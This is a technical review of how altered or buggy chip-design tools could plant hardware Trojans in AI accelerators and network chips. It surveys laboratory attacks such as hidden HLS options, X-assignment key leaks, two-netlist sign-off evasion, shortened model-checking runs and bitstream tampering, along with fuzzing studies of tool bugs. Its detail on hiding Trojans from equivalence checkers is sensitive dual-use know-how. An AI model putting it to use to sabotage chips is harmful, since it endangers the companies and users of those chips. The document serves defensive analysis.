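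The larger drawback comes from specifying how the circuit should work as well as what it should compute. If the designer fixed every gate, the tool would have nothing left to optimise. A reasonable compromise is to fix what every register must hold after each clock tick and let the tool choose the gates in between. This rules out retiming, in which the tool moves registers to even out delays, so the chip may run more slowly. The tool could also still choose gates that are too weak or that wear out early, which need separate checks because they compute the right function at first.

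*EDA Tools Trust Evaluation Through Security Property Proofs* evaluates a tool by its output instead of its code. The researchers ran an AES circuit through Design Compiler and proved security properties of the output. But a tool that tampers with only certain designs could pass this test and still corrupt the next chip, so a design house would have to repeat the proof for every chip it designs.

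### How hard checking is

All of this is useful only if checking is practical. *Equivalence Checking and Simulation By Computing Range Reduction* (2015) describes how to compare two versions of a block of gates without memory by building a logical formula that has a solution only if the versions differ. Software called a SAT solver then searches for a solution. Trying every input is impractical even for small blocks. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 128 input bits, and so 2^128 possible inputs.

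In complexity theory, this problem is called co-NP-complete. A difference is easy to demonstrate with a single input that produces different outputs, but proving that no such input exists can be very hard. Nobody knows a method that always does so in a reasonable time, and finding one would prove that P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

In the worst case, checking equivalence is at least as hard for circuits with memory as for circuits without it, and probably harder, because the problem is PSPACE-complete. The checker has to work out which states the circuit can reach over time, and just 50 flip-flops allow about 10¹⁵ states.

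Neither result depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a basic problem of this kind, takes exponential time. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a new algorithm, but the algorithm would make little difference to the worst case. Aaronson (2026) gives its running time as roughly exp(n/√log n), where n is the size of the problem. Even when n is a million, √log n is only about four, so the running time is still astronomical.

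Most real designs are much easier to check than the worst case because synthesis leaves much of their structure intact. If the tool has kept the registers, the checker can pair each register in the RTL with one in the netlist and compare only the gates between them, as many small blocks without memory. It can then divide each block further by finding matching wires inside it. If a function with 200 inputs splits into ten pieces with 20 inputs each, trying every case takes about 10 million trials instead of 10⁶⁰.

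*Equivalence Checking and Simulation By Computing Range Reduction* notes that methods of this kind work well on quite large circuits if the two versions are very similar, but become less effective as the versions diverge. Retiming makes them diverge because it moves the registers. Multipliers can also be difficult to check because there are several ways to build one, and two designs may have few internal wires in common. AI accelerators contain huge numbers of multipliers, but many are copies of the same circuit, so a design house that keeps those copies separate in the netlist can check one and reuse the result.

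A malicious tool could deliberately write an atypical netlist that is so hard to check that the checker runs out of time. The attacker gains only a delay if the design house treats the timeout as a failure. But if engineers under pressure fall back on simulation for that block, a Trojan with a long counter could go undetected.

Checking a design is hardest when there is no trustworthy version to compare it with, such as when a design house buys RTL or generates it with a high-level synthesis tool. Koushanfar and Markov, in *Designing Chips that Protect Themselves*, suggest using simulation to find parts of a circuit that stay inactive in normal use, then applying slower mathematical methods to those parts. They regard it as a hallmark of a backdoor if a circuit has states that it can reach only after a very long sequence of steps, as with the 50-bit counter.

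### One payload for many designs

An attacker inside a tool vendor still has to write a payload that does something useful in designs they have never seen, even if no customer's checks would catch the change.

Some payloads do not need to recognise the design. A program by Popryho and colleagues finds hiding places automatically, without any information about what the circuit is for. It looks for rarely active parts of a netlist using SCOAP scores, which measure how hard it is to set a wire to a particular value or to observe that value from outside. Its patterns are meant for testing detectors, so they leave the chip's visible behaviour unchanged. A harmful version could corrupt a signal, but the attacker would not know what the signal did or which input would set off the Trojan. A hidden counter could set it off instead. Such a payload could make many firms' chips fail, but it would be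 a poor way to steal anything in particular. *TPAD* calls these uninformed attacks, and its checkers caught between 87.5% and 99.998% of those in its tests, depending on the circuit.

An attack that steals data or takes control of a chip has to target a specific design. An accelerator's matrix-multiplication unit has little in common with a switch's packet-forwarding logic, and rival accelerators differ in their number formats and memory arrangements. A payload written for one company's custom logic would probably not work on another's, and might stop working when the targeted company redesigned its chip.

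Standard blocks make the attacker's job much easier. Accelerators and network chips need standard interfaces to exchange data with other hardware, and Synopsys and Cadence sell many of the blocks that provide them. An attacker inside either company could look for the exact source code of that company's products, which is simpler and more reliable than working out what an unfamiliar circuit does.

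Public communication standards could also provide a common trigger. Roy and colleagues point out that an attacker could activate a Trojan by sending a secret combination over a network. A Trojan in a widely used Ethernet block could respond to the same unusual packet in several companies' chips. It would be harder to get a trigger to an accelerator's multipliers, because software transforms outside data many times before it reaches them.

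Companies seldom disclose everything they buy, so it is unclear how many such blocks rival AI chips share. Some suppliers deliver blocks as finished layouts, which a synthesis tool never processes, so an attacker would have to alter those through the place-and-route tool or at the supplier.

A Trojan that reaches more firms also has more chances to be found. If 20 design houses each had a 10% chance of noticing it, the chance that all of them missed it would be about 12%. But this assumes their checks are independent. If all 20 relied on the same checking program and it had been corrupted too, they might all miss the Trojan.

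## Laboratory attacks by altered design tools

Researchers have tested attacks through design tools in the laboratory, either by changing a tool's code or by imitating what a changed tool would do. The broadest study, *CAD-Base* by Basu and colleagues, looked for ways to abuse the software at seven stages of chip design. Other researchers examined single stages in more depth. The experiments show fairly clearly that a tool can alter a chip. It is less clear whether a design house would notice, because the researchers ran only a few of the checks that a commercial chip goes through.

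### High-level synthesis

A C program specifies what to calculate, but not in which clock cycle or on which multiplier. A high-level synthesis tool must work out a schedule and build a controller, the part of the circuit that steps through it. Engineers have no other controller to compare with the tool's, so an attacker who alters the tool has a lot of freedom in changing the controller.

In *Black-Hat High-Level Synthesis* (2018), Pilato, Basu and colleagues built a malicious version of Bambu, an open-source design tool. They added three attacks, which are switched on by options that the help menu doesn't list. They then used the tool to turn standard test programs, such as a Fourier transform and a speech coder, into circuits.

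In one attack, the tool slows the circuit by adding empty steps to its schedule, which the circuit takes only after it has run 65,536 times. The answers stayed correct, but the Fourier transform became up to 17% slower. The empty steps added less than 1% to the area of each circuit, and the counter that triggers them added between 0.4% and 2.1%. At the experiment's 500 MHz clock speed, a circuit that needs 10,000 cycles per run would reach 65,536 runs in 1.3 seconds, so engineers could see the slowdown when they tested the first chips. A real attacker would want a longer counter, which would add little area because each extra bit doubles the number of runs before the slowdown starts.

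Another attack wastes power. When an adder or multiplier is idle, the altered circuit feeds it changing inputs and discards the results. With at most four such units altered per circuit, the area grew by less than 3%, and the speech coder used over 20% more power. Because the attack uses only idle units, it would affect an AI accelerator least when the chip was busiest.

The remaining attack weakens encryption. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles each block of data in ten rounds. After a particular sequence of four inputs, the altered circuit runs only seven rounds, which makes the key easier to recover. The change added 2.8% to the circuit's area. The attack also required an accomplice at the company designing the circuit to tell the tool which variable counted the rounds.

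Pilato and colleagues simulated all the circuits, and the results were correct until something triggered the encryption attack. They also measured code coverage, which shows whether the tests exercise every line of the design. Coverage was the same with and without the Trojans, although matching it required a slightly modified version of the slowdown attack.

Pilato and colleagues argue that sequential equivalence checking, which can compare a C program with the RTL made from it, would miss all three attacks. This is convincing for the slowdown and the wasted power, which don't change the answers, but less so for the encryption attack. They reason that the circuit behaves correctly until someone supplies the trigger, but a formal check covers inputs that nobody has tried, so it could find the trigger if it ran to completion.

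*CAD-Base* also used an altered Bambu and shares several authors with the earlier paper, so it is not an independent confirmation. One of its attacks uses idle arithmetic units to calculate a wrong but plausible answer, which replaces the right one when the trigger arrives. Basu and colleagues put the average increase in area at under 5%. Their text gives a maximum of 13%, but their chart's scale stops at 3%, so one must be wrong. Another attack targets an AES circuit with a 192-bit key. It makes the round counter go up in twos, so the circuit performs only six of its 12 rounds. This attack increased the area by less than 2%.

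Even if the altered block grew by 13%, the change would be hard to notice on a large chip. If the block made up 1% of the chip, the whole chip would grow by 0.13%. Nobody would have a clean version of the block to compare it with.

The equivalence check after logic synthesis would miss these Trojans, so Basu and colleagues suggest formally comparing the RTL with the C program, though they considered the methods for this immature in 2019. They also suggest adding monitoring circuits to the chip, as long as a different tool generates them. A design house would also do better to write its own tests, because Bambu generates a test program along with each circuit, and an altered version could write tests that avoid the trigger.

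These attacks reach only the blocks that a team generates from C. RTL that engineers write by hand never passes through the tool.

### Logic synthesis and the dispute over unspecified behaviour

Logic synthesis starts from RTL, so the design house usually has a trustworthy reference to compare the netlist with. It has no such reference for behaviour that the RTL leaves open. In Verilog, an engineer can assign the value X to a signal to show that its value does not matter in some case. A simulator treats X as unknown, but a synthesis tool may replace it with 0 or 1, whichever makes the circuit smaller.

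Fern's 2016 doctoral dissertation, *Verification Techniques for Hardware Security*, showed how an attacker could use this freedom to leak a secret key. Part of it first appeared in a 2015 paper with Kulkarni and Cheng. In the simplest example, a circuit changes four bits of data in one of three ways, depending on a two-bit control signal. The signal has four possible values, and the RTL does not specify what the circuit should do for the fourth. Fern made the circuit output the key in that case.

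Cadence's equivalence checker, Conformal, compared the original RTL with the altered RTL and then with an altered netlist, and found no difference either time. This was not a bug in Conformal, because the RTL allows any output in the fourth case, including the key.

Fern then found the same weakness in a publicly available elliptic curve cryptography processor with over 300,000 gates. The processor's outputs hold the answer when a calculation finishes, and their values before that normally don't matter. At one intermediate step, the RTL does not specify some control bits that affect an output. Fern used these bits to put the key on that output, so an attacker who could see only the processor's outputs could read it.

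The processor's RTL left 538 bits unspecified. Fern's analysis classified 231 of them as safe, 35 as definitely dangerous and 272 as possibly dangerous. Spyglass, a lint tool (a program that searches code for risky constructions), then showed that 39 of the 272 would matter only in cases the circuit could never reach.

All of these changes were made by hand, so they show where a malicious tool could hide its changes but don't demonstrate a working one. Fern lists a malicious design tool and a disgruntled employee as possible attackers.

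Basu and colleagues reply that commercial design teams do not normally write this kind of RTL, because the finished gates can behave differently from the simulated design. They add that an equivalence checker misses the change only if it is set to let X match anything, and that lint tools flag the Xs anyway. They therefore rate the impact of attacks through logic synthesis as low.

Their experimental support comes from a test by Pilato and colleagues of a three-state controller that detects the bit pattern 001. The controller's description leaves its behaviour undefined for some combinations of state and input. The researchers made two changes to the netlist, adding an unauthorised transition between two states and adding a fourth state. Conformal reported both changes. According to Basu and colleagues, each made this tiny circuit 14% larger.

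This result and Fern's can both be right, because the test used a different circuit and did not repeat Fern's use of X. The disagreement is mostly about how companies write RTL and configure their checkers, and neither side gives figures for that. An engineer might leave the Xs in because, in Fern's measurements, replacing every X in the processor's control unit with 0 made the unit almost 8% larger.

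Low impact seems a fair rating for a design house that bans X assignments, enforces the ban with a lint tool and gets its equivalence checker and synthesis tool from different vendors, but much depends on one setting in the checker. Polian, Becker and Regazzoni point out in *Trojans in Early Design Steps* that companies customise their design tools heavily through scripts, and that changing a tool's default settings may be enough for an attack. Someone who controlled the synthesis tool and could edit the checker's script might not need to corrupt the checker itself.

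In *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions*, Dai and Yavuz describe a method that determines which states a controller can reach, then searches for Trojans in the transitions its designer left undefined. The method works on both RTL and netlists and needs no trusted version of the design.

Fern also studied weaknesses that a ban on X would not remove. The wires that connect the parts of a chip carry meaningful data only in some clock cycles, and engineers rarely test what they carry in the other, idle cycles. Fern used the idle cycles to build a hidden channel in a chip running Linux. The channel let an ordinary user see data that the administrator was reading and writing in memory. If a synthesis tool added such a channel to a netlist, an equivalence check should catch it, because the RTL defines what the wires do in idle cycles. The check would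 not catch a channel that was already in the RTL, whether the RTL was purchased or generated by a high-level synthesis tool.

### A Trojan that passes a correct equivalence check

Attackers can still hide logic in the netlist when X is banned. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Why You Should Care About Don't Cares*, used combinations of signals that can never occur, which exist even in fully specified designs. Suppose a circuit always makes one signal 0 when another is 1. An attacker can add logic that outputs a bit of the key if both are ever 1.

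The altered circuit computes the same function as the original, so an equivalence checker correctly passes it. To get the key, the attacker has to make the circuit malfunction. Hu and colleagues do this by speeding up the clock until one of the two signals arrives too late. The circuit then uses an outdated value for that signal, so both signals appear to be 1 and the circuit outputs the key bit.

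Hu and colleagues mainly considered attacks from suppliers of ready-made circuit blocks, but they also name compromised synthesis tools as a route. A malicious tool would have an advantage because it could keep the extra logic, which an honest synthesis tool sometimes removes as redundant.

The attack requires control of the clock, which makes it less useful against AI chips in a data centre, because someone renting time on an accelerator could not normally change its clock speed. Hu and colleagues also describe a version that needs no malfunction. It adds activity that cannot affect the outputs but wastes power and may reveal information to someone measuring the chip's power use.

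### Changing the design as the tool writes the last file

Most of the evidence on synthesis comes from edited RTL or netlists, but Krieg, Wolf and Jantsch altered the tools themselves in *Malicious LUT* (2016). EEJournal described their FPGA attack in 2017.

An FPGA builds its logic from lookup tables, small memories that store the output for each combination of inputs. A table with four inputs has 16 entries. If the same wire drives all four inputs, they are always all 0 or all 1, so the circuit uses only the first and last entries. The altered synthesis tool stores a coded instruction in the other 14.

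The circuit behaves exactly as the RTL specifies until the altered place-and-route tool writes the bitstream, the file that configures the FPGA. The tool then recognises the code and changes the first or last entry as instructed. The Trojan is active from then on and needs no rare input to set it off. The trigger takes up a single lookup table. EEJournal's *3 Tales of Hardware Hacking* gives the example of a processor that should run a certain instruction only for an administrator but, after the change, runs it for anyone.

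Checks on the RTL and the netlist cannot find the change because the tool makes it later. EEJournal concludes that only an equivalence check between the design and the bitstream would reliably catch it, which would require FPGA makers to publish their bitstream formats. The article also notes that the altered logic exists only in the computer's memory, so closing the tools between synthesis and the final step would remove it. It adds that placing the Trojan usefully requires knowledge of the particular design, so this is easier for a corrupt engineer than for a corrupt tool.

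Researchers built a bitstream check for the iCE40, a small FPGA with a format that engineers had worked out, and it detected the Trojan. *Malicious Routing*, by Ahmed, Wiersema and Platzner, then presented an attack designed to get around such checks. Their altered tool puts the Trojan in the bitstream but leaves it disconnected from the rest of the circuit. A 2024 version of the attack adds the missing connection only while the FPGA is being programmed, so checking the final bitstream is not enough if another program can still change it.

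This is more worrying for FPGAs than for AI accelerators, because accelerator designers can read the layout file with other companies' software. The closest equivalent for an accelerator would be a place-and-route tool that exports a different layout from the one it reports.

### Place and route, and the two-netlist attack

Basu and colleagues first propose two ways a place-and-route tool could make a chip unreliable without changing its logic.

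A changing signal on one wire disturbs the wires beside it, an effect called crosstalk. A malicious tool could mark an area of the chip as blocked, forcing wires to go around it and run too close together. Basu and colleagues could not change the source code of Encounter, a Cadence layout tool, so they imitated the attack with a script. The number of wire pairs at risk of crosstalk rose in all eight designs they tried, including the Arm Cortex-M0.

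The other method weakens the power supply. Power reaches the gates through several layers of metal joined by small vertical connections called vias. Removing 38 pairs of vias from the Cortex-M0's layout lowered the voltage in part of the chip. Gates with too little voltage switch more slowly and may fail.

Neither change adds logic gates, so measuring the area would not reveal it, but unaltered sign-off tools can detect both. Basu and colleagues measured the power problem with Synopsys's PrimeRail, which marked the weak regions in yellow and red.

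Basu and colleagues' two-netlist attack gets a faulty layout through sign-off. The place-and-route tool produces one netlist that describes a healthy design, which goes to the equivalence, timing and power checks, and another that matches the faulty layout, which goes to the LVS check. Each check passes because the files it compares match. They write that design houses never compare the two netlists, because both come from the same database and engineers assume that they match.

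The same method could hide a Trojan. A malicious place-and-route tool could work out a controller's states from the netlist, add a transition or a state, and include the addition only in the layout and its matching netlist. Conformal caught this kind of change after logic synthesis, but according to Basu and colleagues, nobody looks for it at the place-and-route stage.

They suggest extracting a netlist from the finished layout and proving it equivalent to the healthy one, but say that no software could do the extraction. LVS tools do extract a circuit from the layout, so whether the attack works may depend on which netlist the design house gives the tools as a reference. Comparing the logic would reveal an added Trojan but not crosstalk or weak power connections, which leave the logic unchanged. Finding those requires measuring the wires in the layout file.

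Pilato and colleagues were more sceptical about Trojans from layout tools, although the two papers share authors. They argued that an attacker would have to fit the Trojan into free space, find suitable signals in the layout and evade unknown tests. The first two objections seem stronger against a foundry than against a place-and-route tool, because the tool receives the netlist and determines where the free space will be.

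The main weakness of the two-netlist attack is that these experiments did not show it working. Basu and colleagues report no test of the hidden Trojan. In the wiring and power experiments, they showed that the faults are possible by comparing healthy and faulty layouts, but they did not give sign-off tools a false netlist to see whether the faults would get through.

### Tools that only check

The other attacks in *CAD-Base* leave the design alone and make checking or testing less effective.

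Bounded model checking can prove that a circuit cannot do something forbidden, such as output its key, within a given number of clock cycles. The tool copies the circuit's logic once for each cycle and links the copies in sequence. A solver then searches for inputs that break the rule. Unlike random testing, this method can find a rare 128-bit input that would trigger a Trojan.

A malicious model checker could search fewer cycles than the user asked for. Basu and colleagues used the open-source tool SymbiYosys to see what this would miss:

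| Design with a Trojan or bug | Found within 5 cycles? | Fewest cycles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Yes | 3 |
| Two AES circuits | Yes | 4 |
| Arm Cortex-M0 | Yes | 4 |
| Two RISC processors | No | More than 100 |

The AES results fit the way such a Trojan works, since a search that stops after three cycles cannot reach the end of a sequence of four particular consecutive inputs. The RISC processor results show that an unaltered tool can also miss a Trojan if engineers set the search too short.

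The running time may reveal the malicious tool. For one AES circuit, the search took 27 seconds at four cycles and 19 seconds at three. Basu and colleagues suggest a better test, in which the design house adds a fault that appears only in the last cycle of the search. If the tool reports no problem, it did not search all the cycles. This test takes little work and needs no second vendor. However, a tool that shortened the search only for certain security rules could still pass, so the added fault should break the same kind of rule as those that matter.

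Timing tools are vulnerable through the gate library, which lists the delay of each type of gate. Basu and colleagues could not alter Synopsys's PrimeTime itself, so they gave it a false library in which two types of gate appeared four to eight times faster than they were. In the attack they envisage, the tool would generate the false figures internally, so checking the library file would not reveal them.

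The false timing figures make the software that creates factory tests look for slow gates in the wrong places. In nine designs, including the Cortex-M0, more defective chips would have passed the tests. The attack adds nothing to the chip. Basu and colleagues say that no later step checks the timing results, but a design house could repeat the analysis with another vendor's tool and a separate copy of the library.

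The researchers also altered the factory tests directly. They modified Atalanta, an open-source program that generates input patterns to reveal manufacturing defects, so that a few patterns no longer detected certain defects. In five small benchmark circuits, the share of defects that the tests could detect fell by at most 1.17%, according to the paper's text, although the scales on its charts end at around 0.3%. A foundry working with the attacker could then put a Trojan in one of the untested places. Without the foundry's help, the main result would be a few more faulty chips.

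After a chip is made, engineers look for design mistakes by recording a few of its internal signals and reconstructing others from them. Basu and colleagues replaced two of the 32 signals chosen by a free program, SigSeT, with less useful ones, which reduced the amount engineers could reconstruct by at most 3.8%. They also suggest that a tool could leave some flip-flops out of the chip's test circuitry, but they could not try this because they knew of no open-source tool for that step and could not imitate the step with a script.

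To guard against attacks like these, Basu and colleagues recommend designing a chip with one vendor's tools and checking it with another's. They worry that engineers will not know which tool to believe if the two disagree. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because engineers will at least know where to look, even if it takes them some time to find out which tool was wrong.

### How serious the attacks are

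Basu and colleagues rate the attacks by whether they are practical to launch, whether they are hard to detect and how much damage they could do. The last column adds what the researchers did in the laboratory.

| Stage | Practicality | Stealthy | Impact | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level synthesis | High | Yes | High | Altered Bambu's code |
| Verification | High | Yes | High | Ran SymbiYosys for fewer cycles |
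| Logic synthesis | High | No | Low | Altered a netlist |
| Place and route | High | Yes | High | Used a script with Encounter and removed power connections |
| Timing analysis | Low | Yes | Medium | Gave PrimeTime a false library |
| Validation after manufacture | Low | Yes | Low | Changed SigSeT's choice of signals |
| Manufacturing test | Low | Yes | Low | Altered Atalanta |

Some of these ratings are too high. In the text, the wiring and power faults have a medium impact rating, and only the Trojan hidden with two netlists has a high one. The table's high rating for place and route therefore comes from the attack that Basu and colleagues did not test.

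The rating for verification is also inconsistent with others. They define an attack as practical if it needs no accomplice. They rate the manufacturing test attack low because a test program cannot put a fault in the chip, so the attack depends on the foundry. A model checker cannot put a Trojan in the chip either, yet they rate that attack's practicality as high. An altered model checker could hide an accidental bug on its own, but it could hide a Trojan only if someone else had added one.

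That leaves high-level synthesis as the best-supported of the serious attacks, because the researchers changed a real tool and the tool produced working Trojans.

### How far the experiments apply to AI chips

In these experiments, researchers changed the code only in tools they were free to modify. With commercial tools, they used scripts and false libraries instead. These methods are a reasonable way to find out what a malicious tool could do, but they do not show how hard it would be to add the attack to Design Compiler or Innovus without the vendor's other engineers noticing.

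The circuits were also small. The main commercial design in *CAD-Base* was the Cortex-M0. AMD's MI455X has more than three million times as many transistors, assuming four transistors per Cortex-M0 gate. Fern's cryptographic processor was larger than the Cortex-M0, but Fern altered it by hand. None of the studies used a modern AI accelerator or a data-centre network chip.

A Trojan of a given size is harder to find in a bigger chip with billions of transistors, but companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a chip check it more thoroughly than a university laboratory can. None of the researchers put an altered design through the full set of commercial checks, with tools from several vendors, so the experiments give little direct evidence about whether every check would miss the change.

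Automation is another gap. Polian and colleagues explain that a malicious tool would have to find a suitable place in each design, create a payload to fit it, and get the result past the checks. It would have to do all this reliably on the first try. In most of the experiments, a person did at least one of these jobs. For example, Fern chose where to put the leak, and the encryption attack needed an accomplice to identify the round counter.

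The slowdown and power attacks by Pilato and colleagues come closest to full automation. Their tool chose where to make the changes in eight different programs without any information about what the programs did. In one program that used pointers heavily, it put the empty steps where they had little effect. Even so, this is the best laboratory evidence that one altered tool could damage many unrelated designs. The attacks make a chip slower or increase its power use, but neither steals anything. This supports the theoretical point that a payload for many companies' chips is easier to write if it only has to do harm.

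## Bugs and security holes found in real design tools

Design tools also produce wrong circuits by accident. The netlist then no longer matches the RTL, which can look just like sabotage, so the history of such errors gives some idea of how long a deliberate change might go unnoticed. Some bugs also let an outsider attack a chip or a company through an honest vendor's tool.

Researchers usually look for these bugs by fuzzing (running a program on many random inputs). Since there is no single correct netlist, they also need a way to recognise a wrong one.

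### Wrong netlists from synthesis tools

Herklotz and Wickerson (2020), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in FPGA Synthesis Tools*, used equivalence checking to test synthesis tools for FPGAs. Their program, Verismith, generates random but valid Verilog, runs a synthesis tool on it and checks whether the resulting netlist computes the same function. The Verilog is fully specified, so a mismatch cannot come from the unspecified behaviour that Fern exploited. The tests took 18,000 hours of processor time.

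| Tool | Maker at the time | Random designs | Wrong netlists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yosys 0.8 | Open source | 26,400 | 7,164 (27.1%) |
| Yosys 0.9 | Open source | 26,400 | 611 (2.3%) |
| Vivado 2018.2 | Xilinx | 47,992 | 1,134 (2.4%) |
| XST 14.7 | Xilinx | 47,992 | 539 (1.1%) |
| Quartus Prime 19.2 | Intel | 80,300 | 0 |
| Quartus Prime Lite 19.1 | Intel | 43 | 17 (39.5%) |

These figures count failed tests, and one bug can cause many failures. All 17 failures in Quartus Prime Lite came from a single Verilog function, and Vivado's 1,134 fell into at least five distinct cases. In one of them, the circuit should have used only the lowest bit of a two-bit input, but Vivado passed both bits through, so the circuit produced 2 instead of 0.

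The Yosys developers fixed most of the reported bugs within a day. Xilinx confirmed its bugs and said it would fix them in future releases. Herklotz and Wickerson did not report the XST failures because Xilinx no longer maintained that tool.

Herklotz and Wickerson ran 837 randomly generated designs through four releases of Vivado, from 2016.1 to 2018.2, and 15 of them failed in every release. Other designs failed in a later release after working correctly in earlier ones. A bug that makes a widely used commercial tool produce wrong netlists can therefore go uncorrected for about two years. That may be partly because few engineers write code as strange as a random generator does.

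An equivalence check caught all these wrong netlists, and a careful design house runs the same kind of check on its own chips. The results show that synthesis tools introduce errors, but not that the errors would get through a full commercial flow. However, Herklotz and Wickerson warn that teams with large designs often skip checks after synthesis or leave them until late in the project.

Their method could also miss bugs in Yosys, because they used Yosys itself to read the original Verilog for the equivalence check. If Yosys misread a line, the same error would appear on both sides of the comparison, and the check would pass. They point out that comparing the Yosys netlist with another tool's netlist avoids this. No tampering was involved here, but one vendor's corrupted code would cause the same problem if it were in both the synthesis tool and the checker.

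Other fuzzers have had similar success. VlogHammer, from YosysHQ, found bugs in Yosys, Vivado, XST, Quartus and every simulator it covered except Mentor's ModelSim, three of the four. *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs* (2025) describes 15 bugs reported to vendors in five months, nine of which the vendors confirmed as new.

Bugs turn up in real designs too. Solt and Razavi (2025) report in *Lost in Translation* that Yosys's optimisations introduced an error into the floating-point unit of CVA6, an open-source processor. They found the error only because they were fuzzing the processor for other reasons.

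### Errors during place and route

Place-and-route tools edit the netlist after engineers have finished most of their checks, so engineers have fewer chances to catch a mistake made at this stage. In *Finding and understanding bugs in FPGA place-and-route engines*, Cosgrove, Donaldson and Wickerson (2026) ran 57,316 randomly generated netlists through AMD's Vivado 2024.2. In 1,904 cases (3.3%), the output netlist did not match the input.

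The failures were traced to two bugs in Vivado. In one, Vivado replaced an input that always carried a 1 with a constant 0. AMD confirmed this bug and fixed it in Vivado 2025.2. AMD passed the other bug report to its developers but had not confirmed the bug when the paper came out. Both bugs were in the tool's edits to the logic. The method cannot detect mistakes in how the tool places gates or routes wires.

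Cosgrove and colleagues first compared each pair of netlists with a SAT solver. If the solver ran out of time, they simulated both netlists with 100,000 random inputs. The solver found every mismatch they detected, but it proved only 3,475 pairs equivalent. For almost 90% of the netlists that Vivado completed, the only evidence of correctness was that the random inputs produced no difference.

That is reasonable evidence against ordinary bugs, which tend to show up often, but poor evidence against a Trojan with a rare trigger. Similarly, a long record of successful fuzzing makes accidental errors less likely but provides very little evidence about whether a tool alters only certain designs.

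### Evidence on tools for advanced chips

Vivado and Quartus configure their makers' own FPGAs. Designers of AI accelerators use different products, and far fewer public studies have tested those.

*SynFuzz* (Saravanan, Patnala and colleagues, 2025) tested Yosys, Synopsys's Design Compiler and Cadence's Genus on ten pieces of code that triggered known bugs in Yosys. Yosys produced faulty netlists, while the two commercial tools produced correct ones. This is only mildly reassuring, because there was no particular reason to expect Synopsys or Cadence to have made the same ten mistakes as Yosys.

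The paper also reports seven new synthesis bugs, listed by their location in four open-source designs. At least one, in an RSA encryption circuit, looks more like a fault in the design than in a tool, because two different sources drive the same register. Code like that can behave differently in simulation and in gates even when the synthesis tool makes no error. Saravanan and colleagues say that Cadence's Conformal missed these bugs, but if the fault is in the RTL itself, an equivalence checker would not be expected to flag it.

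More worryingly, they altered a gate library so that the synthesis tool would choose certain gates over others, and used it to make a malicious version of a small processor, which Conformal passed. If a library describes a gate's function incorrectly, a checker that reads it will make the same error as the synthesis tool, even if the two come from different vendors.

The clearest evidence of faults in high-end commercial products concerns checking tools. In *Who checks the checkers?*, Pardalos, Donaldson and colleagues tested three major commercial programs that compare a C-like program with RTL. Licence terms prevented them from naming the products, but they give tools from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens as examples of such programs.

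They generated small programs that take no input and always compute the same number, then used the checkers to compare each program with a circuit that outputs that number. A correct checker should always report a match. When a checker wrongly reported a mismatch, it also gave the output it expected. The researchers then built a circuit that outputs that wrong number and ran the check again. If the checker now reported a match, it had accepted two different designs as equivalent.

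Nine months of testing found 16 bugs in three products, including nine false approvals. In one case, the checker accepted 252 when the right answer was 255. The vendors of two products confirmed all 12 bugs in them, seven of which were false approvals, and released fixes for some during the testing. The third vendor had not confirmed the four bugs in its product by publication.

This weakens one defence against a malicious high-level synthesis tool, since Basu and colleagues recommended this kind of comparison. Pardalos and colleagues note that an attacker could use such a bug to get malicious code past the checker. The attacker would have to write a C program with the right combination of features, because every bug needed at least two features to interact. The results do not carry over directly to Formality and Conformal when they compare RTL with a netlist, because many of the bugs involved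 conversions between C-like number types, which do not arise in that comparison.

Vendors know more about their tools' bugs than they publish. In *Bottom-Up Generation of Verilog Designs for Testing EDA Tools*, Vieira, Gomes and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for Cadence, describe ChiGen, a fuzzer built to test Cadence's Jasper. They say that ChiGen has found problems in proprietary tools but call its results on Jasper "classified information". They list 13 problems in open-source tools, mostly crashes. Cadence's use of this testing is a good sign, but its customers cannot use the results to judge how far to trust Jasper.

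### Hiding a change behind a translation bug

An attacker who knows about a bug in a design tool that hasn't been tampered with can write a design that exploits it. Solt and Razavi built TransFuzz to look for such bugs. It is a fuzzer that generates random circuits, runs them in several simulators and compares the outputs. It found 31 new bugs in four open-source tools: Yosys and the simulators Verilator, Icarus Verilog and CXXRTL. Twenty of these were translation bugs, in which the tool translates the RTL incorrectly. The bugs received 25 CVE numbers, the public identifiers for security flaws.

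*Lost in Translation* uses these bugs to build small pieces of RTL that should always output 0 but output 1 when the faulty tool processes them. The paper assumes that the attacker contributes code to the design or to a tool that processes it. Such an attacker could add a line that lets any program read protected memory if one of these outputs is 1. A reviewer who reads the RTL correctly will conclude that the output is always 0 and the line is harmless. But if the synthesis tool has the bug, the finished chip will have the backdoor.

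A faulty simulator can also fail to show a real backdoor in the RTL, so the design passes its tests. A correct synthesis tool then builds the backdoor as written.

Solt and Razavi demonstrated the attack on their own copy of CVA6, where it disabled the check that keeps ordinary programs out of the operating system's memory. They also used it in a purchased circuit block connected to Ibex, another open-source processor. The block followed the rules for the shared connection when engineers verified it but broke them in the finished design.

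Solt and Razavi call these changes "nearly undetectable", which seems too strong for a design house that uses several suppliers' tools. If the synthesis tool misreads the RTL, the netlist no longer matches it, and an equivalence checker without the same bug should report the difference. If a simulator hides the backdoor, running the same tests in another simulator may reveal it, which is how TransFuzz found the bugs. The attack is more dangerous when the design house checks a tool's output with the same program or one that shares its code. The attack also works only if the victim runs a version that still has the bug.

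### Design files that attack the computer

A design file can also do harm without changing the chip. *HeisenTrojans* tested six open-source tools and found 37 distinct bugs, 12 of which an attacker could exploit to run their own code. The tools included Yosys, two simulators and a program for viewing simulation results. The researchers did not test commercial tools, because fuzzing is much slower and less reliable without the source code.

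The researchers turned one of these bugs, in a synthesis tool they do not name, into a working attack. The tool copied text into a space of 1,024 bytes and then calculated where to write next. If the text was too long, the calculation used its full length instead of the length of the part that fitted, so the tool wrote outside the space. By choosing the text carefully, the researchers could change the address of the tool's next instruction. Their file then made the tool run instructions they had chosen, which printed a harmless message. A real attacker could start another program instead, though taking full control of the computer would normally require a second flaw in the operating system.

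The circuit in the file is legitimate, so checks on the RTL, netlist or layout find nothing wrong. A seller of circuit blocks could deliver such a file as part of an ordinary product, perhaps encrypted to protect its design. Most of the code in a modern system-on-chip comes from outside the design house, so engineers routinely open files from other companies. One popular block could carry the attack to many firms that use a tool with the same flaw, without anyone breaking into a tool vendor.

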